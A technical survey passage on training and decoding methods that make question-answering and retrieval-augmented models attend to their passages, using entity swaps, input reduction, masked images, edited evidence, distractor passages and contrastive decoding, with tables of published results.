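Random tokens have a similar weakness, because a model can often recognise nonsense without consulting the passage. Keeping the part of speech preserves the grammar but not the sense. Welbl and colleagues give two swaps of the verb: "Who betrayed the monks in Italy?" is a sensible question, and "Who built the monks in Italy?" is not. (Their experiments left past-tense verbs alone, so these are only illustrations.)

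Replacing an entity in the question with another of the same type leaves a well-formed question that the passage probably doesn't answer. The question's wording alone doesn't show this, so the model has to compare the entity in the question with those in the passage. Automating the replacement requires a tool that recognises entities and a large stock of replacements. Welbl and colleagues collected an average of 5,126 entities per type from Wikipedia paragraphs.

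A masked language model, such as BERT, predicts a hidden word from the words around it. Its samples fit the sentence well, but the program does not control how they change the meaning. If the hidden word is "Italy", the sample might be "France", which removes the answer, "Europe", which doesn't, or "Italy" again.

The choice of replacement also matters when researchers alter a model's internal values instead of its input. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) note that switching the replacement between zero, average and resampled values can reverse the ranking of methods for finding the components behind a behaviour.

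### Answer-changing and answer-preserving edits

If an edit changes the answer, the target should be the new answer if the program has it, and otherwise the no-answer label. These examples train the model to respond to a difference. If an edit preserves the answer, the target should stay the same, which trains the model to ignore the difference. The same operation can produce either kind of edit, as the samples "France" and "Europe" show.

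Confusing changes that preserve the answer with changes that alter it trains the model to make mistakes. Welbl and colleagues' program changed "annual" to "every year" in a question about carriage fees for television channels, and the answer was still £30m. Labelling that question "no answer" would teach the model to refuse a question because it was reworded. The opposite error occurs if a program changes "When did Luther graduate?" to "When did Luther enrol?" but keeps the year of his degree as the target. The passage gives 1501 as the year he entered the university, so this example would train the model to ignore the verb and return a familiar date. Ignoring a change that should alter the answer is called undersensitivity.

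Welbl and colleagues read 200 edited questions, 100 of each of two kinds. They counted a question as valid if it was well formed and now had a different answer or no answer.

| Result of the edit | Same part of speech (%) | Same entity type (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 51 | 84 |
| Syntax error | 10 | 6 |
| Incoherent | 24 | 5 |
| Same answer as before | 15 | 5 |

A no-answer label is arguably correct for an incoherent question too, because a question about building monks has no answer. The clear labelling errors are the 15% and 5% in the last row, plus any valid questions that the passage answers differently. Incoherent questions cause a different problem, because the model can learn to refuse them by recognising nonsense. Welbl and colleagues used only entity swaps for training.

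They took these questions from a search for edits that did not change the model's answer. A rewording such as "every year" leaves the answer unchanged, so the search probably finds more rewordings than random editing would. Anyone who trains on random edits should therefore measure the validity rate on random edits.

### Input reduction

One way to find out how much of a question a model needs is to delete words until its answer changes. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, call this input reduction. Let f(y | x) be the probability of the model's original answer y given the question x, and let x₋ᵢ be the question without word i. The importance of that word is

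f(y | x) − f(y | x₋ᵢ)

The procedure deletes the least important word, recalculates the importance of the remaining words, and repeats as long as the model's answer stays the same. Feng and colleagues estimated importance from gradients, which takes one run of the model instead of one per word. They also followed several possible deletions at each step to find the shortest question that kept the answer.

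The tested models predate BERT. When the SQuAD question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to the single word "did", the model still gave the correct answer, "Colorado Springs experiments", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. The reduced questions averaged 2.27 words. People scored 80.6 F1 on the full questions but only 31.7 on the reduced ones.

The question "Did" is so strange that it is hard to know how a model should respond. A more informative example uses a passage in which two American football teams practise at different universities. The first word removed from the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" was "Broncos". The remaining text still looks almost like a normal question, but it now applies to both teams. The model gave the same answer and was about as confident as before.

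Feng and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on reduced questions. They maximised

Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(· | x̃))

where the first sum covers ordinary examples, x̃ is a reduced question and λ sets the weight of the second sum. The entropy H = −Σ p log p measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the answers. With two possible answers, it is 0.69 for an even split and 0.06 for a split of 99 to 1. The second sum therefore pulls the model towards a flat distribution on reduced questions, and λ was small (0.001 for SQuAD).

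| Measure | SQuAD, before | SQuAD, after | VQA, before | VQA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's score on full questions | 77.41 | 78.03 | 61.61 | 61.54 |
| Words left after reduction | 2.27 | 4.97 | 2.30 | 2.87 |
| People's score on reduced questions | 31.72 | 51.61 | 40.60 | 51.85 |
| People who preferred them to random cuts (%) | 53.70 | 62.75 | 61.60 | 61.88 |

The reduced Tesla question became "spend Astor money on?", and the model's confidence in the answer fell to 0.52. Part of the improvement in people's scores must come from having more words to read. The last row controls for this by comparing each reduced question with a randomly shortened version of the same length. The result of that comparison improved by nine points on SQuAD but hardly at all on VQA, so there is good evidence only on SQuAD that the model came to depend on more meaningful words.

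Feng and colleagues also trained on questions cut at random to the same lengths. This improved neither accuracy nor the length of the reduced questions, so the gains depended on searching for deletions that left the model's prediction unchanged. Welbl and colleagues later found the reverse for entity swaps.

### Searching for edits the model ignores

Welbl and colleagues wanted edited questions that a person would recognise as questions. Their search works as follows:

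1. Record the model's answer to the original question and the probability it gives that answer.
2. Replace an entity in the question with another of the same type, trying up to a fixed number of random candidates.
3. Stop if the old answer has become more probable than it was for the original question.
4. Otherwise, keep the five edited questions that come closest and change them again, up to six times.

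In one case, the question "What was Fort Caroline renamed to after the Spanish attack?" became one about Robert Oppenheimer. BERT still answered "San Mateo", and its confidence rose from 98% to 99%.

The error rate is the share of questions for which the search finds at least one such edit, excluding questions the model declined to answer before any edit. It is a worst case over many attempts, so a rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of all swaps fool the model. It also doesn't count swaps that leave the answer unchanged but slightly lower the model's confidence, although these are errors too.

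To train against these errors, Welbl and colleagues added edited questions with a no-answer label. The total loss is

L(original examples) + λ · L(edited examples)

and λ = 0.25 worked best on validation data for SQuAD 2.0. They compared random entity swaps with swaps found by a small search, which they repeated throughout training as the model changed. The budget in the table is the number of candidates per step, 32 at the smallest and 256 at the largest.

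| Dataset and training | Errors, smallest budget (%) | Errors, largest budget (%) | F1, answerable | F1, unanswerable | F1, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, original data | 44.0 | 54.7 | 77.1 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
| SQuAD 2.0, random swaps | 4.5 | 18.9 | 72.2 | 80.7 | 76.5 |
| SQuAD 2.0, searched swaps | 11.0 | 28.3 | 76.4 | 77.1 | 76.7 |
| NewsQA, original data | 34.2 | 37.3 | 53.1 | 61.6 | 54.8 |
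| NewsQA, random swaps | 7.1 | 20.8 | 53.6 | 62.1 | 55.3 |
| NewsQA, searched swaps | 20.1 | 29.1 | 50.4 | 67.1 | 53.9 |

Random swaps cut the error rate on SQuAD 2.0 from 44.0% to 4.5% at the smallest budget. At the largest budget, the error rate with swaps was four times as high, so the smallest-budget result overstates how well the defence works. The model also lost 4.9 F1 points on answerable questions. The overall F1 of 76.5 barely reflects this loss because the model gained 4.7 points on unanswerable questions, and the test set contains about as many of each.

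To check whether the model had only learned which entities appear in the replacement list, Welbl and colleagues tested it with a second list of the same size that shared no entities with the first. At the largest budget, the error rate was 51.7% for the model trained on the original data and 20.7% for the one trained with random swaps. Most of the improvement carried over to new names but may not extend to other kinds of edit.

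Different models tend to fail on the same questions. RoBERTa had an error rate of 34.5% and BERT 54.7%, and BERT failed on 90.7% of the questions that RoBERTa failed on. The search succeeded less often on questions beginning with "what", which made up 42.1% of its successes and 56.4% of its failures. Welbl and colleagues suggest that "what" gives little indication of the type of answer, so the model cannot just pick the only person or date in the passage and has to use more of the question.

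### Why random swaps worked better than searched ones

Training on random swaps led to fewer errors on both datasets than searching for a model's worst errors and training on those. Welbl and colleagues mention "adversarial overfitting" as a possible cause, in which the model learns to resist the particular edits the search finds. The search made only one change per question during training, but could make up to six in the test.

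The search also narrows the training data. When it found no successful edit for a question, Welbl and colleagues used a different example, so the model was not trained further on swaps it already handled. Random sampling continues to cover the whole range of swaps, including the easy ones.

Labelling errors are another likely cause. The search selects edits that leave the model confident, and an edit that happens to preserve the answer should do that. Searched examples may therefore include more questions wrongly labelled as having no answer. Nobody measured how common these errors were during training, but the 5% found in the hand check shows that they occur.

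A more sceptical explanation is that random swaps reduced errors just by making the model refuse more often, not by making it read more closely. The SQuAD results fit this, because random swaps lowered F1 on answerable questions much more than searched swaps did. The explanation doesn't fit NewsQA, where random swaps barely changed scores on either kind of question and still cut errors to 7.1%, while searched swaps lowered scores on answerable questions by 2.7 points and left errors at 20.1%.

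Familiar names may account for some of the difference on SQuAD. At the largest budget, random swaps beat searched ones by 9.4 points with the entities used in training, but by only 3.1 points with new entities. On NewsQA, however, the lead grew from 8.3 to 11.0 points with new entities.

Feng and colleagues needed a search and Welbl and colleagues did not. One plausible reason is that a question cut at random to two words is visibly broken, so a model can learn to treat it differently without learning anything about normal questions. Swapping an entity at random leaves a normal question that the model can reject only by checking it against the passage. If so, random sampling, which needs no extra runs of the model, is enough when the edits are natural.

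### Training data with only one plausible answer

Welbl and colleagues also tested whether entity swaps help stop a model from returning a number just because it is the only one in the passage. They trained BERT on SQuAD questions whose paragraphs contained just one person, date or number that could be the answer, then tested it on paragraphs that contained several. A control model was trained and tested on a shuffled mixture of the same data.

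| Type of answer | F1, biased data | F1, biased data with random swaps | F1, control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 63.1 | 66.6 | 78.1 |
| Date | 58.2 | 65.6 | 81.7 |
| Number | 48.0 | 58.9 | 80.5 |

Swapping an entity in a "how many" question keeps the words "how many" and the number but changes the target to "no answer", so the rule fails on one question in each pair of original and swapped questions. The swaps recovered about a third of the loss on numbers and dates, and less of the loss on people. In a second version of the experiment, which had no separate validation data, the gain on numbers was similar (from 54.5 to 64.5), but the gain on people was only 0.3 points.

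The swaps also helped with passages to which other researchers had added a distracting sentence, raising F1 on one such set from 66.0 to 70.3. This gain is more encouraging than the lower error rate because these tests change the passage, while training had changed only the question.

### Masking objects and words in visual questions

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing for Robust Visual Question Answering*, mask parts of both the image and the question. For the question "What color is the man's tie?", with the answer "green", their method does the following:

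1. List the objects in the image whose names are similar to the nouns in the question and answer.
2. Use gradients to score how strongly each object affects the probability of the correct answer.
3. Take the highest-scoring objects until they hold 65% of the total weight, and remove them from the image.
4. Give the model the question with only the removed objects. If "green" is among its top predictions, set the target for the masked image to "not green".

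"Not green" means that the correct answer gets a target of zero, without another answer replacing it. Like the penalty used by Zhu and colleagues, this trains the model to avoid an answer. The question version masks the most influential word, leaving "What color is the man's ▢?", and sets the target the same way. That target is harder to justify because the image still shows a green tie, which makes "green" a possible answer to the vaguer question.

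The check in step 4 can also fail for the models that most need the training. A model that answers from the question alone will output "green" whichever objects it receives. Its gradients may then highlight the wrong objects, leaving the tie visible in the masked image and making the target false. *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision* (2020) avoids relying on the model in this way by masking the regions marked as relevant in human attention maps, but few datasets have such maps.

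Chen and colleagues tested the method on VQA-CP v2, the dataset with shifted answer frequencies that Zhu and colleagues used. They applied it to UpDn, a plain model, and to LMH, which trains UpDn alongside a question-only model so that UpDn is less likely to relearn what the question alone predicts.

| Model | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 39.68 | 41.93 | 12.68 | 45.91 |
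| UpDn with masked examples | 41.16 | 43.96 | 12.78 | 47.48 |
| LMH | 52.45 | 69.81 | 44.46 | 45.54 |
| LMH with masked examples | 58.95 | 84.37 | 49.42 | 48.21 |

Masking added 6.5 points to LMH but only 1.5 to the plain model, so by itself it did little to remove the dependency on the question. Most of LMH's gain came from yes/no questions, where improvement is weak evidence that a model uses the image, as it was for Zhu and colleagues' penalty. On VQA v2, where answer frequencies don't shift between training and test, masking lowered LMH's score by about 1.7 points overall and 4.6 on yes/no questions.

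*Counterfactual VQA* (2020) objects that generating training examples changes the answer frequencies in the training data, when VQA-CP is meant to test whether a model can cope with those frequencies. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, raise a related doubt about methods that direct a model's attention to the relevant parts of an image. They found that random, meaningless cues improved VQA-CP scores about as much as cues from people, so the gains came from less overfitting to the question and not from better use of the image. They did not test masking, but the same control there would be to mask random objects, keep the "not green" target and measure how much of the gain remains.

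Chen and colleagues found that accuracy fell as they let less closely related objects into step 1, which is some evidence that the choice of objects matters. They also report that the most influential objects became more relevant to the question, but this is expected because they measured relevance with the same word similarity that the method uses to choose objects.

An extended version, *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing and Training for Robust Visual Question Answering* (2021), also removes any box that overlaps a chosen one by 60% or more, because object detectors often return several overlapping boxes and removing one may leave the tie visible in another. It replaces the all-or-nothing target with 1 − p, where p is the model's probability for the correct answer given only the removed objects. If p is 0.9, the target for "green" on the masked image is 0.1. If p is 0.3, the target is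 0.7, which trains the model to keep answering "green" without the tie.

### Deleting and negating the evidence

People can mark the evidence instead of using gradients to find it. CoQA, a dataset of conversations about stories, records the text that supports each answer. In *Analyzing Semantic Faithfulness of Language Models via Input Intervention on Question Answering*, Chaturvedi, Saha and colleagues (2022) first cut each story off after this text, because later sentences sometimes repeat the evidence. They then deleted the sentences containing the text and trained models to answer "unknown".

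An extractive model can't repeat an answer that is no longer in the story, so Chaturvedi and colleagues put the deleted answer back at the end as a bare word. For the question "Where does Alan go after work?", the edited story reads "Alan works in an office. park." The lone word is an obvious cue, so they made a second test set in which GPT-3.5 wrote a full sentence containing the answer. The table gives F1 against the original answer before and after training. F1 should stay high on the original stories and fall on the edited ones.

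| Model | Original stories | Evidence deleted, bare word added | Evidence deleted, full sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 76.1 → 76.4 | 55.6 → 5.7 | 51.5 → 42.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 87.0 → 86.2 | 59.9 → 5.1 | 42.9 → 6.0 |
| XLNet-large | 86.3 → 83.1 | 48.1 → 5.6 | 46.9 → 22.1 |

The problem had almost disappeared on the bare-word test, which resembles the training data. The full-sentence test shows that BERT-base had mostly learned to refuse to answer when a stray word ended the story, while RoBERTa-large had learned something more general. On HotpotQA, even BERT-base fell to 3.1 F1 with full sentences, so the outcome depends on the data as well as the model. XLNet-large also replied "unknown" more often to questions it could have answered, doing so on 10.7% of the shortened but intact stories, up from 2.6%.

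Chaturvedi and colleagues then edited stories by hand so that the answer to a yes/no question should reverse. Only about 25 of the 275 CoQA edits just added or removed "no" or "not". In most cases, they rewrote the passage to keep it coherent. RoBERTa-large answered 94.2% of the original questions and 72.7% of the edited ones correctly. It answered both versions correctly in 67.3% of cases, compared with 41.5% for BERT-base.

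Training on deletions made no significant difference to these results. That makes sense, because deletions train the model to detect whether relevant text is present. A negated context still contains relevant text, but the model has to interpret its changed meaning. Training the model to do this requires edits that change the answer, with the new answer as the target, and Chaturvedi and colleagues found such edits too laborious to write in large numbers.

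Some of their labels are debatable. One edit changed a door that had been "kicked in" to one that was open, "leaving the possibility that the killers had been invited in". The new label for "Was the house broken into?" is "no", but "unknown" fits at least as well. So the drop of about 20 points may overstate the fault somewhat.

### Edits that people make

Programs make edits that people seldom would, so training on those edits may not help a model handle real changes to a text. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, tested this with Wikipedia's revision history. They replaced SQuAD passages with other versions of the same paragraphs and kept the questions whose answers still appeared. These edits are meant to leave the answers unchanged.

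Most edits did little harm. Across 16 BERT-type models, F1 on SQuAD 1.1 fell by no more than 1%. Wu and colleagues then collected the passages on which such models failed. GPT-4o answered 93.2% of the SQuAD 1.1 questions in this harder set correctly with the original text and 85.9% with the edited text. The drop shows that newer models share some weaknesses, but it does not measure how often they fail in general, because the passages were chosen for other models' failures.

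One passage lists business people who attended the University of Chicago, and the question asks which CEO of Goldman Sachs is among them. An editor added more names, including Jon Winkelried, described as CEO of another firm and former chief operating officer of Goldman Sachs. GPT-3.5 changed its answer from Jon Corzine to Winkelried. It seems to have matched the words "CEO" and "Goldman Sachs", which appear close together in the new entry.

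Wu and colleagues added naturally edited passages to the training data and retrained six models. The table gives F1 on the harder set made from SQuAD 1.1.

| Model | Original text, before | Original text, after | Edited text, before | Edited text, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 70.45 | 63.44 | 47.60 | 51.87 |
| BERT-large | 83.66 | 80.14 | 70.23 | 67.50 |
| SpanBERT-large | 88.20 | 86.60 | 74.77 | 76.05 |
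| RoBERTa-large | 90.21 | 87.15 | 79.47 | 76.53 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 89.64 | 90.93 | 78.77 | 81.07 |
| DeBERTa-large | 92.50 | 91.84 | 78.48 | 81.53 |

Four of the six improved on the edited text, and five lost accuracy on the original. BERT-large did worse on both, but its relative drop from original to edited text shrank slightly, from 16.1% to 15.8%. By that measure it became more robust, which is a good reason to report both scores and not only the drop. On the harder set made from SQuAD 2.0, all six improved on the edited text.

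They also retrained models on thirteen kinds of synthetic edit, including typing errors, random deletions, synonyms and words sampled from RoBERTa, each applied at a rate of 30%. Training on synthetic edits generally improved performance on natural edits, and some kinds helped more than training on natural edits did. The smallest model, DistilBERT, improved the most, but all the models still did noticeably worse on edited text.

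This is encouraging for synthetic training, but only for edits that preserve the answer. A model that had become less sensitive to the passage's wording could also score better on this test, because the right answer never changes. Welbl and colleagues' edits and the negated stories test whether a model changes its answer when it should, and Wu and colleagues did not test their retrained models on such edits.

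## Training models that answer from retrieved passages

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches a collection of documents for each question and puts the best-matching passages into a language model's prompt. Some of these passages contain the answer, and others only mention names from the question. The model may also be able to answer from what it learned in training.

An irrelevant passage can make a model's answers worse. *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Who is playing Jason on General Hospital?" The language model Llama-2-13B answered this question correctly without a passage, but got it wrong when the search returned a text about the actor Jason Gerhardt, who played a character called Cooper.

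How much an irrelevant passage lowers accuracy depends on the prompt. Llama-2-13B answered 29.6% of a sample from Natural Questions correctly without a passage. With a random passage, it answered 28.2% correctly when the worked examples in the prompt had no passages, but only 17.2% when each example included the top search result. Examples in which the passage was nearly always useful seem to have led the model to rely on whatever passage it received.

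### Abstaining or answering from memory

The fine-tuned readers described earlier mostly learned to predict a no-answer label when the context was unrelated. For a model that can already answer many questions without retrieval, another reasonable target is the answer it would have given without the passage.

Whether a model should abstain or answer from memory when the passages lack the answer depends on what the passages are for. If they are the authority, as with a company's current policies, abstaining is safer, because an answer from memory may be out of date and the user can't easily tell. DisentQA used "unanswerable" as the target for the passage-based answer. If the passages only supplement general knowledge, a model that refuses to answer because the search failed is less useful than one with no search at all. Yoran and colleagues therefore require that relevant passages improve the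 model's answers and that irrelevant ones don't make them worse. *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory* (Li, Rawat and colleagues, 2022) ranks a relevant context first, then the model's own knowledge, then an irrelevant context.

The target also determines what counts as a fault. The attentiveness test penalises a model that keeps its answer after the passage is replaced with an unrelated one, but under the memory target, keeping the answer is correct if the model would have given the same answer without a passage.

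One drawback of answering from memory is that the model may guess. One of Li and colleagues' examples pairs the question "How has British art survived in Normandy?" with a passage about Norman art in Britain. Conventionally fine-tuned models copied "stonework or metalwork" from the passage. Li and colleagues' model answered "In museums (irrelevant context)". It correctly marked the passage as irrelevant, but its own answer looks like a guess. A developer can replace every answer that carries this tag with a refusal, and so doesn't have to choose between the two targets until the system is in use.

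### Training on the model's own answers

Li and colleagues write M for the original model and M′ for the fine-tuned one. For a question q and context c, the targets are

M′(c, q) = a if c is relevant, and M′(c, q) = M(q) if it is not

where a is the answer that the context supports. To obtain M(q), they prompt the original model without a context, using worked examples that include some replies of "I don't know". If the model abstains, the target is "unsure". For edited passages, they substitute the answer much as Longpre and colleagues did, but a language model proposes the false answer.

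SQuAD 2.0 supplies about two-thirds of the training data. Based on the sampling weights, about 43% of its examples have a relevant passage, 5% have an edited passage, 31% have an irrelevant passage and 21% have no passage. Among the examples with a random irrelevant passage, 87% use questions that the original model had answered correctly from memory, so few of them train the model to repeat a mistake.

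The largest model trained in the experiments was PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter language model from 2022. The baseline was a version of PaLM fine-tuned to give the dataset's correct answer whether or not the passage supported it.

- On edited passages, their model gave the passage's answer 24 times as often as the comparison model. The test used only questions that all the original models could answer from memory.
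- On SQuAD 2.0's human-written unanswerable questions, it avoided copying an answer from the passage six times as often as the comparison model, and 1.6 times as often as the original PaLM. This measure doesn't check whether the answer is right, so "In museums" would pass.

Training on edited passages could also teach the model false facts. Li and colleagues checked for this by asking the training questions again without a passage. PaLM's answers matched the false answers 0.7% of the time, up from 0.6% before training. The largest increase in any model was from 6.1% to 7.2%.

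One practical drawback is that M(q) differs between models, so developers have to rebuild the training set for each one.

### Training on the correct answer

Yoran and colleagues used a simpler target, the correct answer in every case. They fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on 1,000 examples from Natural Questions, each with one unedited passage. The passage was equally likely to be the top search result, a low-ranked result (about ninth on average) or the top result for a different question. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers, averaged over three runs.

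| Passages in training | Tested with none | Top result | Low-ranked result | Random passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1 | 42.8 | 37.0 | 31.1 |
| Top result only | – | 46.3 | 38.2 | 31.4 |
| Equal mix | – | 45.7 | 37.9 | 33.8 |

With mixed training, the model scored 33.8% when given a random passage, almost matching the 34.1% of the model trained and tested without passages. Across this dataset and two that require multi-step reasoning, mixed training beat training on top results by 3.2 points when the test passage was random and by 0.2 points when it was the top result.

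If neither the passage nor the model's memory contains the answer, this target trains the model to invent one. Yoran and colleagues tried to prevent that by dropping single-step questions that GPT-3 could not answer unaided. But GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and Llama-2-13B has 13 billion, so the smaller model probably couldn't answer some of the remaining questions unaided.

Li and colleagues' comparison model, which was trained with the same target, raises a more serious concern. They measured how often models trained without edited passages gave the answer in an edited passage.

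| Training without edited passages | PaLM 62B (%) | T5 XXL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer as the target for every passage | 15 | 37 |
| Model's own answer as the target for irrelevant passages | 33 | 54 |
| The same, without TriviaQA | 52 | 69 |

TriviaQA's passages come from a search system, and some contain the answer without supporting it. Removing them helped for the same reason that changing the target did. Every example whose answer doesn't follow from its passage teaches the model that it can disregard the passage. Yoran and colleagues did not test edited passages, so their results would not reveal this problem. Their recipe suits systems that mainly need protection from bad search results, but it is riskier when the documents are supposed to correct what the model remembers.

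### Training with several passages at once

Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *RAFT*, train a model on a question and a set of retrieved documents, some of which are distractors that don't help to answer it. The target is a chain of reasoning that quotes the relevant document word for word and then gives the answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes the loss as the average of

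−log P(reasoning and answer | q, d\*, d₁, …, dₖ₋₁)

where d\* is the relevant document and the others are distractors. In this version, one document always supports the answer, so the developer doesn't have to choose between abstaining and memory, but the model also never learns what to do when the search fails. The required quotation makes answering purely from memory harder, because the model still has to find the right document to copy from. Developers should shuffle the documents, since a model could otherwise find a relevant document that always comes first by its position.

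Zhang and colleagues report consistent improvements on the PubMed, HotpotQA and Gorilla datasets. *An Empirical Study of Retrieval Augmented Generation with Chain-of-Thought* (2024) describes one way to build the training data, using four distractors per question. If a dataset supplies several documents for each question, the distractors come from those that don't contain the evidence. If it supplies only one, they come from other questions' documents. This second method resamples contexts but also keeps the original, and the distractors it produces are probably easier to reject.

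### Random and closely related distractors

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measure how hard an irrelevant passage is to reject. They tell the model to answer from the passage or output "NO-RESPONSE", and define the distracting effect of passage p on question q as

DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

If the model abstains with probability 0.3, the effect is 0.7. A model might also answer from memory despite the instruction, so the score is used only to rank passages for the same question.

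Irrelevant passages near the top of the search results were more distracting than those further down. Re-ranking the results with a second model, which is meant to improve a search, made the irrelevant passages at the top even more distracting. Random passages are therefore a poor imitation of the errors a good search system makes.

Amiraz and colleagues obtained harder distractors in two ways. They modified a search system that represents texts as vectors, subtracting the answer's vector from the question's to favour passages that are about the question but not the answer. They also had a language model write distractors. For "When was Abraham Lincoln born?", one generated passage gives the birth date of Lincoln's son. Others put a wrong answer in a hypothetical setting, deny it or describe it as uncertain.

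To avoid false labels, they exclude any passage that contains the correct answer or that an inference model classifies as supporting it. The same check would catch some false labels among the near-misses discussed earlier.

Fine-tuning on the hard distractors raised accuracy by up to 7.5% compared with fine-tuning on ordinary search results. The gain over random passages could be larger, because ordinary results already include related passages, but this comparison doesn't measure that. Random replacements worked as well as chosen ones in Ahmed and colleagues' experiment with images, so a larger gain can't be assumed.

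### Instruction tuning with the context included

Standard instruction tuning trains a model to respond to an instruction with no supporting text, which rewards answering from memory. *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025) instead places a relevant context before the response and computes the loss only on the response. The researchers trained three models on 29,000 examples and tested them with the context supplied on 11 datasets, including NQ Conflict, which is designed to expose models that don't follow the context.

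| Model | Average, standard | Average, with context | NQ Conflict, standard | NQ Conflict, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52.9 | 59.2 | 54.1 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.7 | 61.5 | 60.7 | 72.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.2 | 66.5 | 58.2 | 71.0 |

The improvement carried over to images. The researchers built vision-language models from the same language models and trained both models in each pair identically on images. The versions that had learned from text with its context scored higher on a test of false statements about images, for example 82.1 compared with 77.9 for the Llama 2 pair.

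These models lost some ability to answer without a context, doing about as well as the standard models or worse. The researchers suggest switching between the two models depending on whether a context is available. Also computing the loss on the context preserved more knowledge but made the model follow the context less, probably because this loss rewards memorising the text.

The training contexts were all meant to be relevant, so the results don't show whether these models can ignore a bad passage. The method also uses no counterfactual inputs. When the researchers trained instead on data that contradicted the model's knowledge, the average score was 53.6, compared with 59.2 for the original data. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Li and colleagues' results, since edited passages made up only about 5% of their SQuAD examples.

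### Minimally rewritten passages

A program that substitutes one answer for another can leave the passage reading unnaturally. Kehelella and Dutta (2026), in *CoffeQA*, instead use GPT-4o-mini to edit the passage. The model identifies the answer's type, proposes a similar alternative, and changes the passage as little as possible to support that alternative, updating any references that must change with it.

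They use these passages for distillation, in which a small student model learns to reproduce the output of a larger teacher. Before using a passage, they check it against the teacher. Let A′ be the new answer, C′ the edited passage and L the teacher's loss, which is lower when A′ is more probable. The score is

[L(A′ | Q, C′) / L(A′ | Q)] / (F1 + δ)

where F1 compares the teacher's actual answer with A′ and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Lower is better, and the main experiments accept scores up to 0.3. Suppose the passage cuts the loss from 2.0 to 0.4 and the teacher answers A′ exactly. The score is about 0.2, and the passage is accepted. If the loss falls only to 1.6, the score is 0.8, because the passage hardly affected the prediction.

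The filter can accept only edits that the teacher follows. On TriviaQA, the Qwen2.5 teacher answered 73.5% of questions correctly with the original passages but 31.5% with edited ones, so the filter would reject many valid edits. The rejected edits may be the examples that a student most needs in order to stop relying on memory.

Each student model was trained on 16 to 256 examples. The baseline used only real examples, while CoffeQA used half real and half edited ones. The table gives average F1.

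| Student | Ordinary test, real only | Ordinary test, half edited | Substituted answers, real only | Substituted answers, half edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | 66.4 | 69.3 | 66.7 | 69.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 66.2 | 67.7 | 49.2 | 53.6 |

However, the baseline is weak because Kehelella and Dutta chose the real examples on which the teacher was least certain between its two most likely words. In their appendix, students trained on 100 real examples averaged 66.0 F1 when the examples came from the least certain third of the data and 72 to 73 when they came from the rest. Choosing better real examples therefore made more difference than adding edited ones. A fairer test would compare the edited passages with the same number of well-chosen real examples.

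### Contrasting two prompts without training

Contrastive decoding leaves the model's weights alone. At each step of writing an answer, the system runs the model on two prompts. One prompt, x, contains the question and its passage. The other, x′, leaves the passage out or replaces it. The score of each possible next token y is

(1 + γ) log p(y | x) − γ log p(y | x′)

where γ sets the strength of the contrast. The score rises for tokens that the passage makes more likely and falls for those that the model would have predicted anyway. In context-aware decoding, x′ contains only the question. In random-passage contrast, it contains the question with another example's passage. These are the inputs that earlier sections used for training and testing, but here they correct the output directly.

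*Accept or Repair* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) discusses two questions that show the benefit and the drawback. In an edited passage, Ireland leaves the United Kingdom in 1971, while the model's stored answer is 1922. In an ordinary passage, the University of Connecticut's women's basketball team holds the two longest winning streaks, the longer of which is 111 games. The probabilities below are invented, and each answer counts as one token. With γ = 1, the new probability is proportional to p(y | x)² / p(y | x′).

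| Question | Answer | With passage | Without passage | Squared, then divided | After contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year of independence | 1922 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| | 1971 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 3.20 | 0.89 |
| | 1916 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Longest streak | 111 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| | two | 0.25 | 0.05 | 1.25 | 0.67 |
| | 90 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The contrast corrects the first answer but makes the second one wrong. The model already gave 111 a high probability without the passage, so the passage could raise it only a little, whereas "two" became five times as likely. With γ = 0.5, 111 would still rank first, by 0.53 to 0.45.

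Lee and colleagues compared the methods on six models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The scores are averages over two datasets with counterfactual passages and three with ordinary ones. The last column gives the number of tokens processed relative to plain sampling.

| Method | Contrasting prompt | Counterfactual passages | Ordinary passages | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | – | 60.3 | 74.7 | 1.00 |
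| Context-aware decoding | question only | 68.1 | 72.6 | 1.18 |
| Random-passage contrast | another passage | 66.1 | 74.4 | 2.00 |
| Instructive decoding | told to ignore the passage | 66.0 | 74.7 | 2.01 |
| Accept-or-Repair | used only for repairs | 72.8 | 77.0 | 1.71 |

Much of the apparent safety advantage of contrasting with a random passage instead of no passage comes from the chosen strength, γ. At γ = 0.5, context-aware decoding gained 5.9 points on counterfactual passages and lost 0.1 on ordinary ones. Random-passage contrast gained 5.8 and lost 0.3, but needed γ = 1 and nearly twice the tokens. At γ = 2, context-aware decoding lost 7.7 points on ordinary passages and random-passage contrast lost 4.2.

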